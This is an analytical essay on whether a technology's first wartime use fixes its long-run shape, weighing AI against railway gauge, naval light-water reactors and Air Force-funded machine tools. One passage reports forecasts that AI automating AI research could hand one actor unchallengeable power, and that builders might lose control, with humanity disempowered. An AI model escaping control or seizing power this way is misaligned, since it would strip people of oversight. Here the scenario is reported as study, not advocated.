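# Does the first wartime use of AI determine its long-run shape?

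## The claim, and the three kinds of wartime use

The first-use claim is that the first major use of a powerful technology in a war sets its path for decades. The usual examples come from the middle of the twentieth century. The US Navy picked a reactor for its submarines, and American power stations ended up with the same type. Wartime codebreakers built some of the earliest electronic computers. Armies have used artificial intelligence (AI) in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran since 2022. If the claim is right, it matters a great deal whether they used it mainly to fight, to find out what an enemy was doing, or to speed up research, including research on AI itself.

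No standard text compares those three uses. The comparison is a way of sorting evidence that historians and economists mostly gathered for other purposes.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that a technology's first major wartime use determines its long-run shape. The weak form is that wartime use only makes some outcomes more likely.

The strong form fails if there is one clear case of a technology that armies used heavily in a war but that then settled into its lasting shape for reasons unconnected with the fighting. The weak form survives any single counterexample, so it is more plausible but also easier to defend lazily. Evidence against it would have to come from many cases. It could show that technologies with a heavy first use in war keep their wartime shape no more often than similar technologies keep the shape they got in peacetime. Or it could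 show that the shapes that lasted were older than the war, or that ordinary costs and demand explain them. A defender of either form must also explain how the effect lasts from the war to the present. The main candidates are early orders, research money, secrecy and the people who worked under it, self-reinforcing progress, and rules.

The first-use claim differs from technological determinism. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes strong determinism as the view that technology follows its own logic and determines social change; a weaker version allows for some feedback from society. Against both, Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through. Someone who holds the first-use claim can agree with Roland, but also believes that the first people to use a technology in war choose for everyone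 who comes later.

### Fighting, spying and speeding things up

Military use covers weapons, targeting, command and logistics. Some of the best-documented AI work is in logistics. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that, during the Iran war, technology experts prototyped dozens of apps while working beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies.

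Intelligence use covers codebreaking, espionage, surveillance and analysis of enemy activity. For example, the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch.

Amplification use means using a technology to speed up research, production or the technology's own development. An AI laboratory does this when it has a model write the code and run the experiments for the next model.

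The categories overlap, and Maven is the best example. The Pentagon's AI chief said that its descendant, the Maven Smart System, has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That sounds like intelligence. But *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) calls the same product a battlefield management system, which is command, and so military use. Which use came first with Maven therefore depends on the year and on who was using it. Maven has also spread well past its first users. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and two months after that report the Coast Guard, which spends much of its time on rescue and law enforcement, put Maven in its modernization plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force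 Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

The phrase "first use of AI" has a deeper problem, which is that it treats AI as a single technology. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) sorts the many kinds of AI system that armed forces have or may soon have, and quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre: "AI is not a discrete technology, like railroads or airplanes." The paper recommends debating particular systems instead. If that is right, as it seems to be, the first-use claim needs testing system by system. For example, a war could settle the design of drone guidance without affecting translation software.

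### What "long-run shape" means

Four features of a technology can last. The first is the dominant design, the version that makers and buyers come to treat as normal. The second is the direction of research, meaning which problems engineers keep working on and which they drop. The third is control, meaning who owns the technology and can refuse it to others. The fourth is the rules for its use, from treaties to professional habits.

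A technology's design, control and main use can change independently, so "the war shaped it" is too vague to test. The internet is an example, though it came out of the Cold War rather than a battle. Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) traces it to a network that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began in the late 1960s. The basic design, which breaks messages into small packets and routes them separately, survives. But private operators had largely taken control by the mid-1990s, and the designers did not foresee that the main use would be personal and commercial e-mail.

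### Path dependence, lock-in and the width of a railway track

The usual explanation for why an early choice lasts is path dependence. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. Path dependence typically requires increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a small model of this, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert sets out in an encyclopedia entry. Buyers arrive one after another and choose between techniques A and B. Some prefer A, which is worth 10 to them at the start, while B is worth 8. For others, these values are reversed. Every ten adoptions of a technique add 1 to its value for everybody. At first people buy the technique they prefer, and the techniques' shares fluctuate. But once A is more than twenty adoptions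 ahead, it is worth more even to buyers whose tastes favor B, so everyone who arrives after that picks A. Lock-in is the point after which later users choose the leading option even if they would once have preferred another.

Suppose an army at war orders thirty of A before any civilian has bought anything. A is now worth 11 to a civilian who would have preferred B, while B is still worth 10, so the army has unintentionally settled the choice between them in A's favor.

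In that version neither technique is better overall. In Arthur's second version, buyers settle on the technique that is worse in the long run. A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth more, and so does every later buyer, because B's value stays at 4 until someone adopts it. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

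Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, replied that people look ahead, so the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They argued that if an inferior technique survives anyway, switching probably costs more than it is worth. Puffert accepts part of this but points out that early users of a new technology generally cannot see which option will pay off. Wartime buyers are probably in an even worse position, since they need something that works this year.

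The history of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, illustrates both sides of the argument and includes a war. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches goes back to coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. He kept their gauge, plus half an inch, for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway of 1830. Visiting American engineers copied him, some only roughly. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) shows that new lines matched their neighbours, so regions with a common gauge formed around whichever line was built first, and by the 1860s eastern North America had nine such regions. Most of the South used 5 feet, because a line out of Charleston had used it and became the trunk of the southern network.

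Armies then relied heavily on railways in the Civil War. The Union general William Sherman supplied 100,000 men and 35,000 animals over a single line of 473 miles, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. The North, which mostly used the standard gauge, won the war, and that gauge then spread across the continent. Jedlička concludes that the war and the Union victory largely made it the standard.

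The timing is wrong for that. Puffert calculates how much of the continental network could be reached from an average point on it without a change of gauge. The figure was 18 percent in both 1860 and 1865. It jumped to 42 percent by 1870 and reached 90 percent in 1890. The jump after the war came mainly from new links between northern regions that already shared a gauge, as grain traffic from the Midwest to the East moved onto rails. Two American railways helped pay a Canadian line to lay a third rail across Ontario so their trains could get through. The defeated South kept building to its own gauge, and its 5-foot mileage more than doubled between 1865 and 1885.

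The South changed its rail gauge in 1886, twenty-one years after the Confederate surrender. Workers moved the rails on 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. Gross (2019) argues in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that a price-fixing cartel of southern carriers made this possible by giving them a place to coordinate and a way to earn back the cost. That cost was low, roughly $150 a mile by one estimate that Puffert cites.

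One decision from the war years did last. In January 1863 Lincoln ordered a gauge of 5 feet for the planned railway to the Pacific. Six weeks later Congress overrode him with *An Act to establish the Gauge of the Pacific Railroad*, which fixed it at 4 feet 8½ inches. But Congress's decision was commercial, made under pressure from midwestern railways and their eastern allies, who wanted trains to run through without a change of gauge.

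The track gauge is a good example of path dependence but a poor example of the first-use claim, because the early events that mattered were a coal tramway and a few peacetime engineering choices. The strong form of the claim fails here, at least for the dominant design, and even the weak form gets little support.

It is less clear how far this carries over to AI. Moving a rail is cheap, but *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes AI models, software tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills as reinforcing one another, which would make switching harder. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts railways, which spread everywhere but had no destructive power, with nuclear technology, which is destructive but relatively secure in government hands. AI is both widespread and potentially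 destructive. Governments therefore have a motive to keep control of AI that they never had with track width, and that control could become hard to reverse even where AI's design does not.

### Three things people run together, and two kinds of effect

Stories about war and technology often merge the invention, the first large-scale use and the first use in war, which are separate events. Railways began in mines, grew large as commercial carriers, and only later moved armies. The transistor came out of Bell Laboratories' telephone research in 1947, but by Ruttan's figures, military and defence buyers still accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960. Much of that military use took place while the United States was at peace. Cases like this support a related but separate claim, that defence spending can greatly affect a technology even without a war.

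Military funding came first in some parts of AI and civilian use in others. The Pentagon was funding AI research in the early 1960s, but companies with private investors developed the large language models of recent years and sold them to the public. In Arthur's terms, civilians had already made a great many adoptions before armies took these models to war. Wartime purchases should therefore have less influence on the models' long-run shape, though this may not hold for drone guidance.

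The other distinction is between a war that speeds a technology up and a war that changes its direction. Ruttan's clearest example of a technology being sped up is jet aircraft. The scientific groundwork was well under way by the late 1930s, and without military money in the Second World War and the Korean War, the change to commercial jets would still have come, but "much more slowly". The Navy's choice of reactor looks like a change of direction, because other designs were available and were dropped.

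Most of what Ruttan claims is about speed. He writes in his abstract that aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries would have been "substantially delayed" without military support. Even that may be too strong, since a *Review article* on his book found the research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn". But even if he is right, a world that got its jet airliners ten years late would by now look much like this one. Effects on speed tend to fade over decades. The first-use claim is about how AI turns out decades later, so it depends mostly on whether wartime use changes the direction of a technology's development.

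### What each scenario predicts

In the military-first scenario, AI takes its lasting form from weapons and command systems. Decades later, civilian AI systems would be adaptations of military ones, much as civilian power reactors descended from a submarine reactor. A few large contractors and their governments would hold the best systems, the rules would resemble arms control, and research would be less open. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) warns that autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions could make research less open, and also expects these weapons to be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. The scenario is wrong if civilian AI diverges from military AI within a few years of a war, with different designs and different owners.

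The intelligence-first scenario predicts systems that are good at watching people, sorting them and guessing what they will do, and a long delay before the public learns where the methods came from. The public can still benefit, as it did when secret intelligence work led to better maps. The American spy satellite programme Corona was so secret that for several months its staff could pass on details only by word of mouth. By 1999 two researchers whom Ruttan cites found it hard to name any significant digital mapping technology without roots in such secret work. The intelligence-first path might also lead to permanent surveillance at home, by police and employers as well as spies, if the agencies that built the tools keep control of them or pass them on to others with few rules attached.

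In the runaway scenario, amplification comes first and progress keeps accelerating because each advance speeds up the next. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a school of thought which holds that AI systems will come to do most AI research, and that even a small lead can then only widen, so nobody else can catch up. The leader could use that lead to gain military superiority and establish an order that nobody else can challenge. In this scenario the distinction between speed and direction no longer holds, because a few months' head start settles who has control. Civilian life decades later would depend on who was ahead at one moment and what they wanted, and even more on whether they could control the AI they had built. A second school expects that they could not, and that humanity would die out or lose power for good.

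Much depends on whether automated research compounds in this way or runs into limits on computing power and energy that AI cannot ease fast enough. A third school, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, expects slower progress in which AI takes over many human tasks without giving any one power a decisive military advantage. On that view, the worries for civilian life are unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, and a wartime lead in AI research would be valuable until others caught up.

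## Military first: how early orders fixed the design of reactors and machine tools

The two well-studied precedents for the military-first scenario are the nuclear power reactor and the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. In each case, an American armed service paid for one of several available designs, and civilian industry then adopted it. The usual explanation is that early military orders tipped the market toward that design. Whether they could have done so depends on how many orders there were, how much each one improved the technology, and how evenly civilian buyers were split among the designs.

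### How many early orders it takes

In the simple version of Arthur's model, an army that orders thirty units of one technology ensures that technology wins the market. Smaller orders can still change the odds. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind his better-known 1989 article, Arthur (1983) treated the market as a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who gains or loses a dollar on each coin toss.

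Suppose two equally common types of buyer, R and S, arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. To an R buyer, A is worth 10 plus the number of people who have already adopted it, while B is worth only the number who have already adopted it. For an S buyer, the 10 goes to B instead. If the first buyer is type R, they choose A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 0. If the first buyer is type S, they choose B. As long as buyers follow their own tastes, each one is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one.

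Buyers stop following their own taste once one option's lead outweighs that taste. Suppose 25 people have adopted A and 14 have adopted B. An S buyer, who prefers B, now gets 25 from A and 24 from B, so even this buyer picks A, and so does everyone afterwards. Either option locks in once it leads by 11. If A leads by exactly 10, an S buyer is indifferent, and the example assumes the buyer sticks with B.

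The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so A's chance of winning at any lead is the average of its chances at a lead one higher and one lower. The chance therefore rises in a straight line, from 0 when A is 11 behind to 1 when A is 11 ahead, and equals A's lead plus 11, divided by 22. With no early orders, that is 11/22, or 50 percent. If an army orders six of A before any civilian buys, the chance rises to 17/22, or 77 percent, and eleven such orders make A certain to win.

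If each adoption adds only 0.1 to a technology's value, lock-in requires A to lead by 101 adoptions, because an S buyer will not switch until the lead exceeds 100. The same eleven orders then barely matter.

| Early military orders for A | A's chance of winning if each adoption adds 1 | A's chance if each adoption adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 77% | 53% |
| 11 | 100% | 55% |
| 101 | 100% | 100% |

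From a level start, the second market also takes much longer to lock in, with an average of 10,201 purchases compared with 121 in the first. Over that many purchases, prices and tastes will probably change in ways the model leaves out.

Civilian preferences matter even more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for a market in which one type of buyer is more common. In the earlier case where each adoption adds 1, if 60 percent of buyers are type R, A wins 99 percent of the time from a level start. Six early military orders for B, the less popular technology, reduce that only to 87 percent, though eleven would still give B the market. So a modest military order is decisive only where civilians are nearly evenly split and each adoption helps the next buyer a lot.

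The model also assumes that nobody owns either technology, that buyers cannot wait, that later purchases do not benefit earlier buyers, and that the benefits of adoption keep growing. Arthur notes that if learning runs out and the values of the two technologies level off at different heights, both can survive. Six orders at the start move A's chances by 27 points, but six orders for A change nothing if B is already fifty ahead. Arthur warns governments that a small subsidy will not bring back a technology the market has dropped, while a large one can drive out the technology that was winning.

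The economist Robin Cowan added a second mechanism, learning about payoffs. As Liebowitz and Margolis explain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, each trial of a technology in Cowan's model both improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. A better option can therefore lose because too few people tried it. Suppose A always pays 5, while B pays 10 six times out of ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 6. Buyers who do not know this try each once and then choose the one with the higher average so far. Four times in ten, B's first trial pays nothing, so everybody buys A from then on and never learns that B is better.

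A planner who cared about later buyers would pay for more trials of B. Armed forces have sometimes paid for extra trials too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several routes to a weapon at once, as the former Los Alamos chemist Cheryl Rofer points out in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015). War does not always narrow the search, because a military customer with enough money and no idea which option will work may run more trials than a civilian one would.

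### Submarines, plutonium and three kinds of reactor

In a reactor, splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons down, and a coolant to carry the heat away. Light water, which is ordinary water, can do both jobs, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched uranium, which is expensive to make. Heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen called deuterium, is another moderator. So is graphite, a form of carbon, which power stations usually pair with a gas coolant. Both can work with unenriched uranium.

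Most of the world's power reactors use light water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time a civilian market appeared, light water was well ahead, and it became entrenched before its rivals were ready to compete.

The Navy wanted an engine that needed no air, so that a submarine could stay under water. A water-cooled reactor suited a submarine because the water also shielded the crew from radiation. Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, ran the program, and it moved fast. Congress authorized the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in July 1951, and the Navy launched it in January 1954. The second, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but the Navy replaced it with a light-water reactor after a few years.

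The move to civilian power was just as quick. In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised the United Nations that the United States would develop peaceful uses of the atom. According to Rofer, the fastest way to keep that promise was to have Rickover's team adapt a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The result was the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which was running less than four years after construction began. In Cowan's account, Rickover proposed Shippingport partly so that he could still learn things useful for a carrier reactor if the Navy shelved the carrier project. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, wanted more research first but lost the argument.

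By the end of 1960 American shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. The two main reactor builders, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or started only eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. In Arthur's example a lead of that size would be decisive, though engineers surely learned less about power stations from building a submarine reactor than they would have from building another power station.

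Britain and France wanted plutonium for bombs. Graphite reactors could make it from natural uranium, so neither country had to build an enrichment plant first. Britain's Calder Hall station, which opened in 1956, supplied weapons plutonium and electricity from the same gas-cooled graphite reactors. France's first power reactors were similar. Canada had no bomb program of its own and no nuclear submarines. Its engineers had experience with heavy water and developed the Candu, a heavy-water power reactor that ran on natural uranium.

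These four countries had access to much the same physics but arrived at three designs, and in three of the four the design fitted a military need. This is good evidence that military purposes affected the direction of reactor development as well as its speed. But four countries is a small sample, and the effect of military purpose is hard to separate from that of fuel supply, because only the United States already had large enrichment plants.

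### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan writes that light water is widely considered inferior. His evidence on availability is load factors, the share of a reactor's maximum possible output that it produces. In international figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had higher load factors than light-water ones, though Cowan acknowledges that the figures do not account for differences in regulation between countries. When he treated each country's average as one observation, light water did much better, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants extremely well, but it still came behind heavy water. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors had also looked more reliable than the rest since the mid-1980s.

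By his cost figures, light water was a reasonable choice at the time, though nobody could know whether it was the best one. A review published in 1954 put the future price of electricity at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour from a boiling-water reactor, which is a light-water type, and 6.5 from a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. The estimate was 6.8 for the pressurized-water type that the Navy used and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. Theodore Stern, who compiled the estimates, cautioned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

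Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that the alternatives to light water failed in the United States mainly because light water gave the most economical and reliable results in the Atomic Energy Commission's experimental and demonstration reactors. The commission then concentrated on light water before utilities began buying reactors commercially. This is a serious rival to Cowan's explanation, but it does not rule his out. Light water already had years of naval development behind it when those trials began, so the results reflect both the design and its head start.

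Light-water reactors have a better record now than when Cowan wrote. American reactors produced about two-thirds of their maximum output in 1990 and have produced around nine-tenths in most years since the early 2000s, so the old complaint about reliability no longer has much force in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues report that the pressurized-water reactor is the most common type in the world and that American regulators have been extending plants' licenses, so that many should run for 60 years. It is hard to judge the original choice from this record, because decades of practice would probably have improved a rival design as well. Arthur argues more generally that when technologies improve with use, a technology's superiority is partly a result of its adoption.

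Construction costs fit Arthur's mechanism less well. A study that Cowan cites estimated that finishing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent and finishing the second cut it by another 4 percent, so the gains from learning shrank quickly. Other factors outweighed those gains. Gillespie and colleagues found that American plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. Likely reasons include safety rules, larger and more complex designs, and inexperienced buyers, since about half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one. If each adoption makes the next one more expensive, construction costs cannot be the source of increasing returns.

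Utilities ordered reactors before they had much evidence of how well they worked, and this explains more. American utilities bought all their commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975. By the time the first full-scale plants came online, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926, according to figures that Cowan takes from Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian.

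In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price, promising electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below what the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold on such terms, but the orders persuaded other utilities that light water was ready. This resembles Cowan's learning mechanism more than Arthur's, except that buyers relied on other utilities' orders instead of test results.

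### The wartime reactor was a different one

The first major wartime use of nuclear reactors was at Hanford, in Washington State, where graphite-moderated reactors that started up from 1944 made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. American utilities did not copy the Hanford reactors, which counts against the idea that the first use in war sets the dominant design. Rofer notes that the few American power plants built with alternatives to light water, such as gas-cooled reactors, were commercial failures.

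The choice that mattered came after 1945. Congress authorized the *Nautilus* during the Korean War, but no nuclear submarine took part in that war. The Navy was preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union. The reactor is the example people most often give for the first-use claim, but it is a case of peacetime military procurement, so its dominant design is evidence against the strong form of that claim.

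The weak form of the claim, that the war made some reactor designs easier to choose than others but did not determine which one prevailed, fits the evidence better. The American government had built its enrichment plants during the war to make bomb material, and light water would have been much harder to adopt without them. Canada's knowledge of heavy water came from a wartime laboratory in Montreal that was part of the Allied bomb effort. Britain and France made plutonium with graphite after the war, using the method proven at Hanford during it.

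Later peacetime decisions also helped to keep light water dominant. Milton Shaw, a Rickover protégé who had led the team at Shippingport, took over reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1964. From about 1968 he put its resources into a single project, a breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal, and ended the national laboratories' work on alternatives. Rofer, a young employee at Los Alamos when its reactor division closed, found little sign that Shaw had consulted the laboratories' senior staff. The breeder program then failed to build its prototype. Rofer thinks this narrowing did more to shape today's American nuclear industry than any other single decision after the Manhattan Project. Utilities were already buying light water reactors, but Shaw's decision made it less likely that they would ever be offered an alternative.

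### Why Britain and France bought light water

Britain and France both moved away from gas and graphite, which is evidence that early military orders had not locked them in. France dropped its gas-graphite line in 1969 and turned to American-designed pressurized-water reactors. Britain held out longer, ordering a second generation of gas-cooled reactors in the 1960s. The first one ordered, Dungeness B, did not produce power until 1983. Britain later built a pressurized-water reactor at Sizewell, which began operating in 1995.

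One reason was American policy. France had hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would spread the French gas-graphite reactor across the continent. The United States offered Euratom members subsidies, but Cowan notes that these covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. This helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries considerably.

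American and European buyers also took encouragement from each other. Europeans saw the rush of American orders in the 1960s as proof of a breakthrough in light-water reactors. American utilities saw that Europeans were prepared to give up their own technology and concluded that light water must be good. The light-water plants the Europeans were copying had barely operated, so the two groups were partly relying on each other's guesses.

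The original reason for gas and graphite had also weakened. A country with enough plutonium, or another source of it, no longer needs its power stations to supply any, and it can buy enriched fuel. The choice then came down to cost, and on that basis the French state utility preferred light water.

Arthur's model leaves out foreign competition because it treats each market as closed. Once a market opens, a design locked in at home has to compete with designs locked in elsewhere, and the one with more orders and more generous subsidies has the advantage. Two of the three military choices described here did not remain dominant designs. Canada, which had no comparable military need, kept its heavy-water reactors. Early military orders can steer a country's industry for a decade or two, but a foreign competitor can undo the effect.

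### The objection that inferior lock-in is rarely shown

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they object that writers on path dependence shift between three different claims. The first is that an early choice sometimes persists and does no harm. The second is that it sometimes turns out to have been a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. The third is stronger and would conflict with standard economics. It holds that people got stuck with a worse option when someone knew, or could have found out, that a better one was feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this takes an odd combination of circumstances, in which somebody knows enough to choose correctly but fails to profit from that knowledge.

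They also quantify their point that the owner of a slow-starting technology can sell below cost at first. In Arthur's example with a hundred adopters, a sole owner of the better technology could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early adopters, while the owner of the worse one could spend only 1,450.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the video recorder. Arthur had suggested that VHS might have beaten a superior rival, Sony's Betamax, through self-reinforcing popularity. They reply that VHS had a larger cassette and so a longer playing time, which buyers wanted. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its launch there. This is also evidence against the first-use claim, because it shows that a head start can disappear quickly when buyers can easily see a difference they care about.

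Liebowitz and Margolis's skepticism goes too far if it means harmful lock-in never happens. Puffert describes how British railways kept small coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although one study he cites estimated that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The mines owned many of the wagons, the rules protected the owners, and the railways would have gained little until most of the wagons were gone. Replacement came only after the government nationalized both industries. Puffert thinks this case may well meet Liebowitz and Margolis's own standard, although nobody has worked out whether changing the rules earlier would have been worth the trouble.

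The objection is partly right about reactors. Cost estimates in 1954 were too uncertain for anyone to have known that light water was worse, if it was. Cowan's evidence supports, at most, the claim that choosing light water was an unforeseeable mistake, and the improvement in American plants makes even that doubtful.

But the reactor market differed from the markets Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind, because the government controlled nuclear fuel, paid for most of the early research and chose which designs to test. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their finding of no empirical support to private markets and add, "In nonmarket contexts less is known". Private companies did sell reactors below cost to win early customers, as their theory predicts, but these companies were already ahead, with experience that the Navy had paid for. Light water may have been the better product, or its makers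 may simply have been better able to take losses.

The first-use claim can also hold when the winning design is no worse than its rivals. If light water and heavy water were equally good and the Navy's preference decided between them, then the Navy shaped the industry without making it worse. Liebowitz and Margolis have a strong case against the claim that early choices lock in worse technology, but a much weaker one against the claim that early choices influence which technology wins.

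### Air Force money and the machine tool

Machine tools such as lathes and milling machines cut metal parts, including parts for other machines. For most of their history, a skilled machinist guided them by hand. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate the job. Both moved the cutting tool with motors and controls that came out of wartime work on aiming guns, but they differed in where the instructions came from.

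General Electric and a few smaller companies developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then played back the tape to make identical copies. In numerical control, programmers worked from a drawing instead of a machinist's recorded movements. They turned the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

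The historian David Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, argued that military money decided between the two. John Parsons, an Air Force subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades, came up with numerical control because he needed to cut difficult curves very precisely. He sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million developing numerical control and getting companies to use it.

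Private industry was slow to invest in numerical control. The Air Force and MIT campaigned until 1953 to interest toolmakers and aircraft companies in it, but only one company, Giddings and Lewis, put in its own money. In 1955 the promoters of numerical control persuaded the Air Force to change a budget for stockpiling machine tools so that it specified numerically controlled machines instead of ones that traced a physical template. Only one fully numerically controlled machine existed at the time, in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force committed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 such machines in its contractors' factories, and to pay the contractors to learn how to use them.

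In Arthur's terms, that is a hundred early orders for a technology with almost no civilian buyers. The orders also changed what toolmakers were trying to build, an effect that Arthur's model leaves out. Toolmakers competed to meet the performance requirements of aircraft companies, whose costs the government covered. Noble says the toolmakers had "absolutely no incentive to produce less expensive machinery for the commercial market".

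Air Force contracts also shaped the choice of programming language. In 1956 Douglas Ross, an MIT engineer, devised a system called APT, for Automatically Programmed Tools, which could direct a cutting tool along as many as five axes. The Air Force liked its flexibility. Contractors could exchange programs, which would help if production had to expand quickly or move after an attack. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked. Their engineers resisted APT, which needed bigger computers and more skilled programmers and was unreliable for years. Senior managers, who wanted Air Force contracts, overruled them. Noble thinks the resulting standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

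Noble also argued that managers favored numerical control because it took decisions away from machinists on the shop floor. This explanation is in tension with his first, military funding, which is better supported. If managers had wanted that control enough to pay for it, numerical control should have spread without the Air Force, but the lack of private interest before 1955 suggests that they did not want it that much.

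Historians disagreed sharply about Noble's book *Forces of Production*, which makes this argument at greater length. A memorial essay, *David F. Noble* (2011), recounts that most academic reviews were positive, but that the labor historian David Brody attacked the book as dogmatic and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but objected that Noble paid too little attention to chronology and to economic explanations. The objection about economic explanations matters most here, since record-playback may have failed because it could only copy what a machinist had already made, which was little help with the shapes that new aircraft needed.

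Another challenge came from B. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan. In letters that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1984, Kuttner wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. By his account, about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make parts to order, and most of these shops had fewer than fifty employees. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, answered with a 1983 survey. It found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines, the same as their share of all machine tools. Kuttner's figure was probably too high, but even Fallows's numbers don't suggest that only large companies could use the technology. Fallows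 also noted that the smallest plants' share was growing as prices fell.

The price fell because small, cheap computers replaced the elaborate controls of the 1950s. Japanese toolmakers, who had licensed much of their early technology from American companies, sold simpler computer-controlled machines to ordinary workshops. In the early 1980s Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of machine tools. The expensive version the Air Force had paid for was standard for roughly two decades. The idea of running a tool from coded numbers lasted, but cheap computers would probably have made it attractive without military orders. If so, the Air Force mostly made it arrive sooner.

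## How wartime research money redirects later invention

The Air Force influenced machine tools mainly by ordering them. Governments at war also pay for research, and that money arrives earlier in a technology's development, while engineers are still deciding what to work on. Most of this funding ends soon after the war. It affects invention decades later only if the people and organizations it brought together continue the same lines of research without it. In the United States, they did so for at least 25 years after the Second World War. After some other wars, the effects faded quickly.

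### How a burst of funding can outlast a war

Suppose a government opens a radar laboratory in 1941 and fills it with physicists from around the country. When the contract ends in 1945, many of them go home, but some take jobs nearby. An electronics company that needs microwave experts then has a reason to open an office there. Suppliers of specialized parts follow the company, a second company follows the suppliers, and students enroll at the local university because they expect to find jobs when they graduate. By 1955 perhaps nobody in the area works on anything from the original contract, but people and companies still have good reason to move there.

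Economists call this clustering agglomeration. Firms in one place can share a university that none of them could support alone, employers and experts find each other more easily, and ideas spread between neighboring firms. The logic is the same as in Arthur's model, except that firms are choosing a place and a field rather than buyers choosing a product. A large enough early push can have lasting effects even if it ends within a few years.

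Wartime research money probably redirects later invention only if people can apply what they learned during the war to other work. A physicist who has built radar sets has many other things to build in peacetime, unlike someone who has spent the war on a product that only armies want.

### OSRD and its contracts

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics feared that public money would limit their freedom. In June 1940 a group of senior scientists led by Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for weapons research. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

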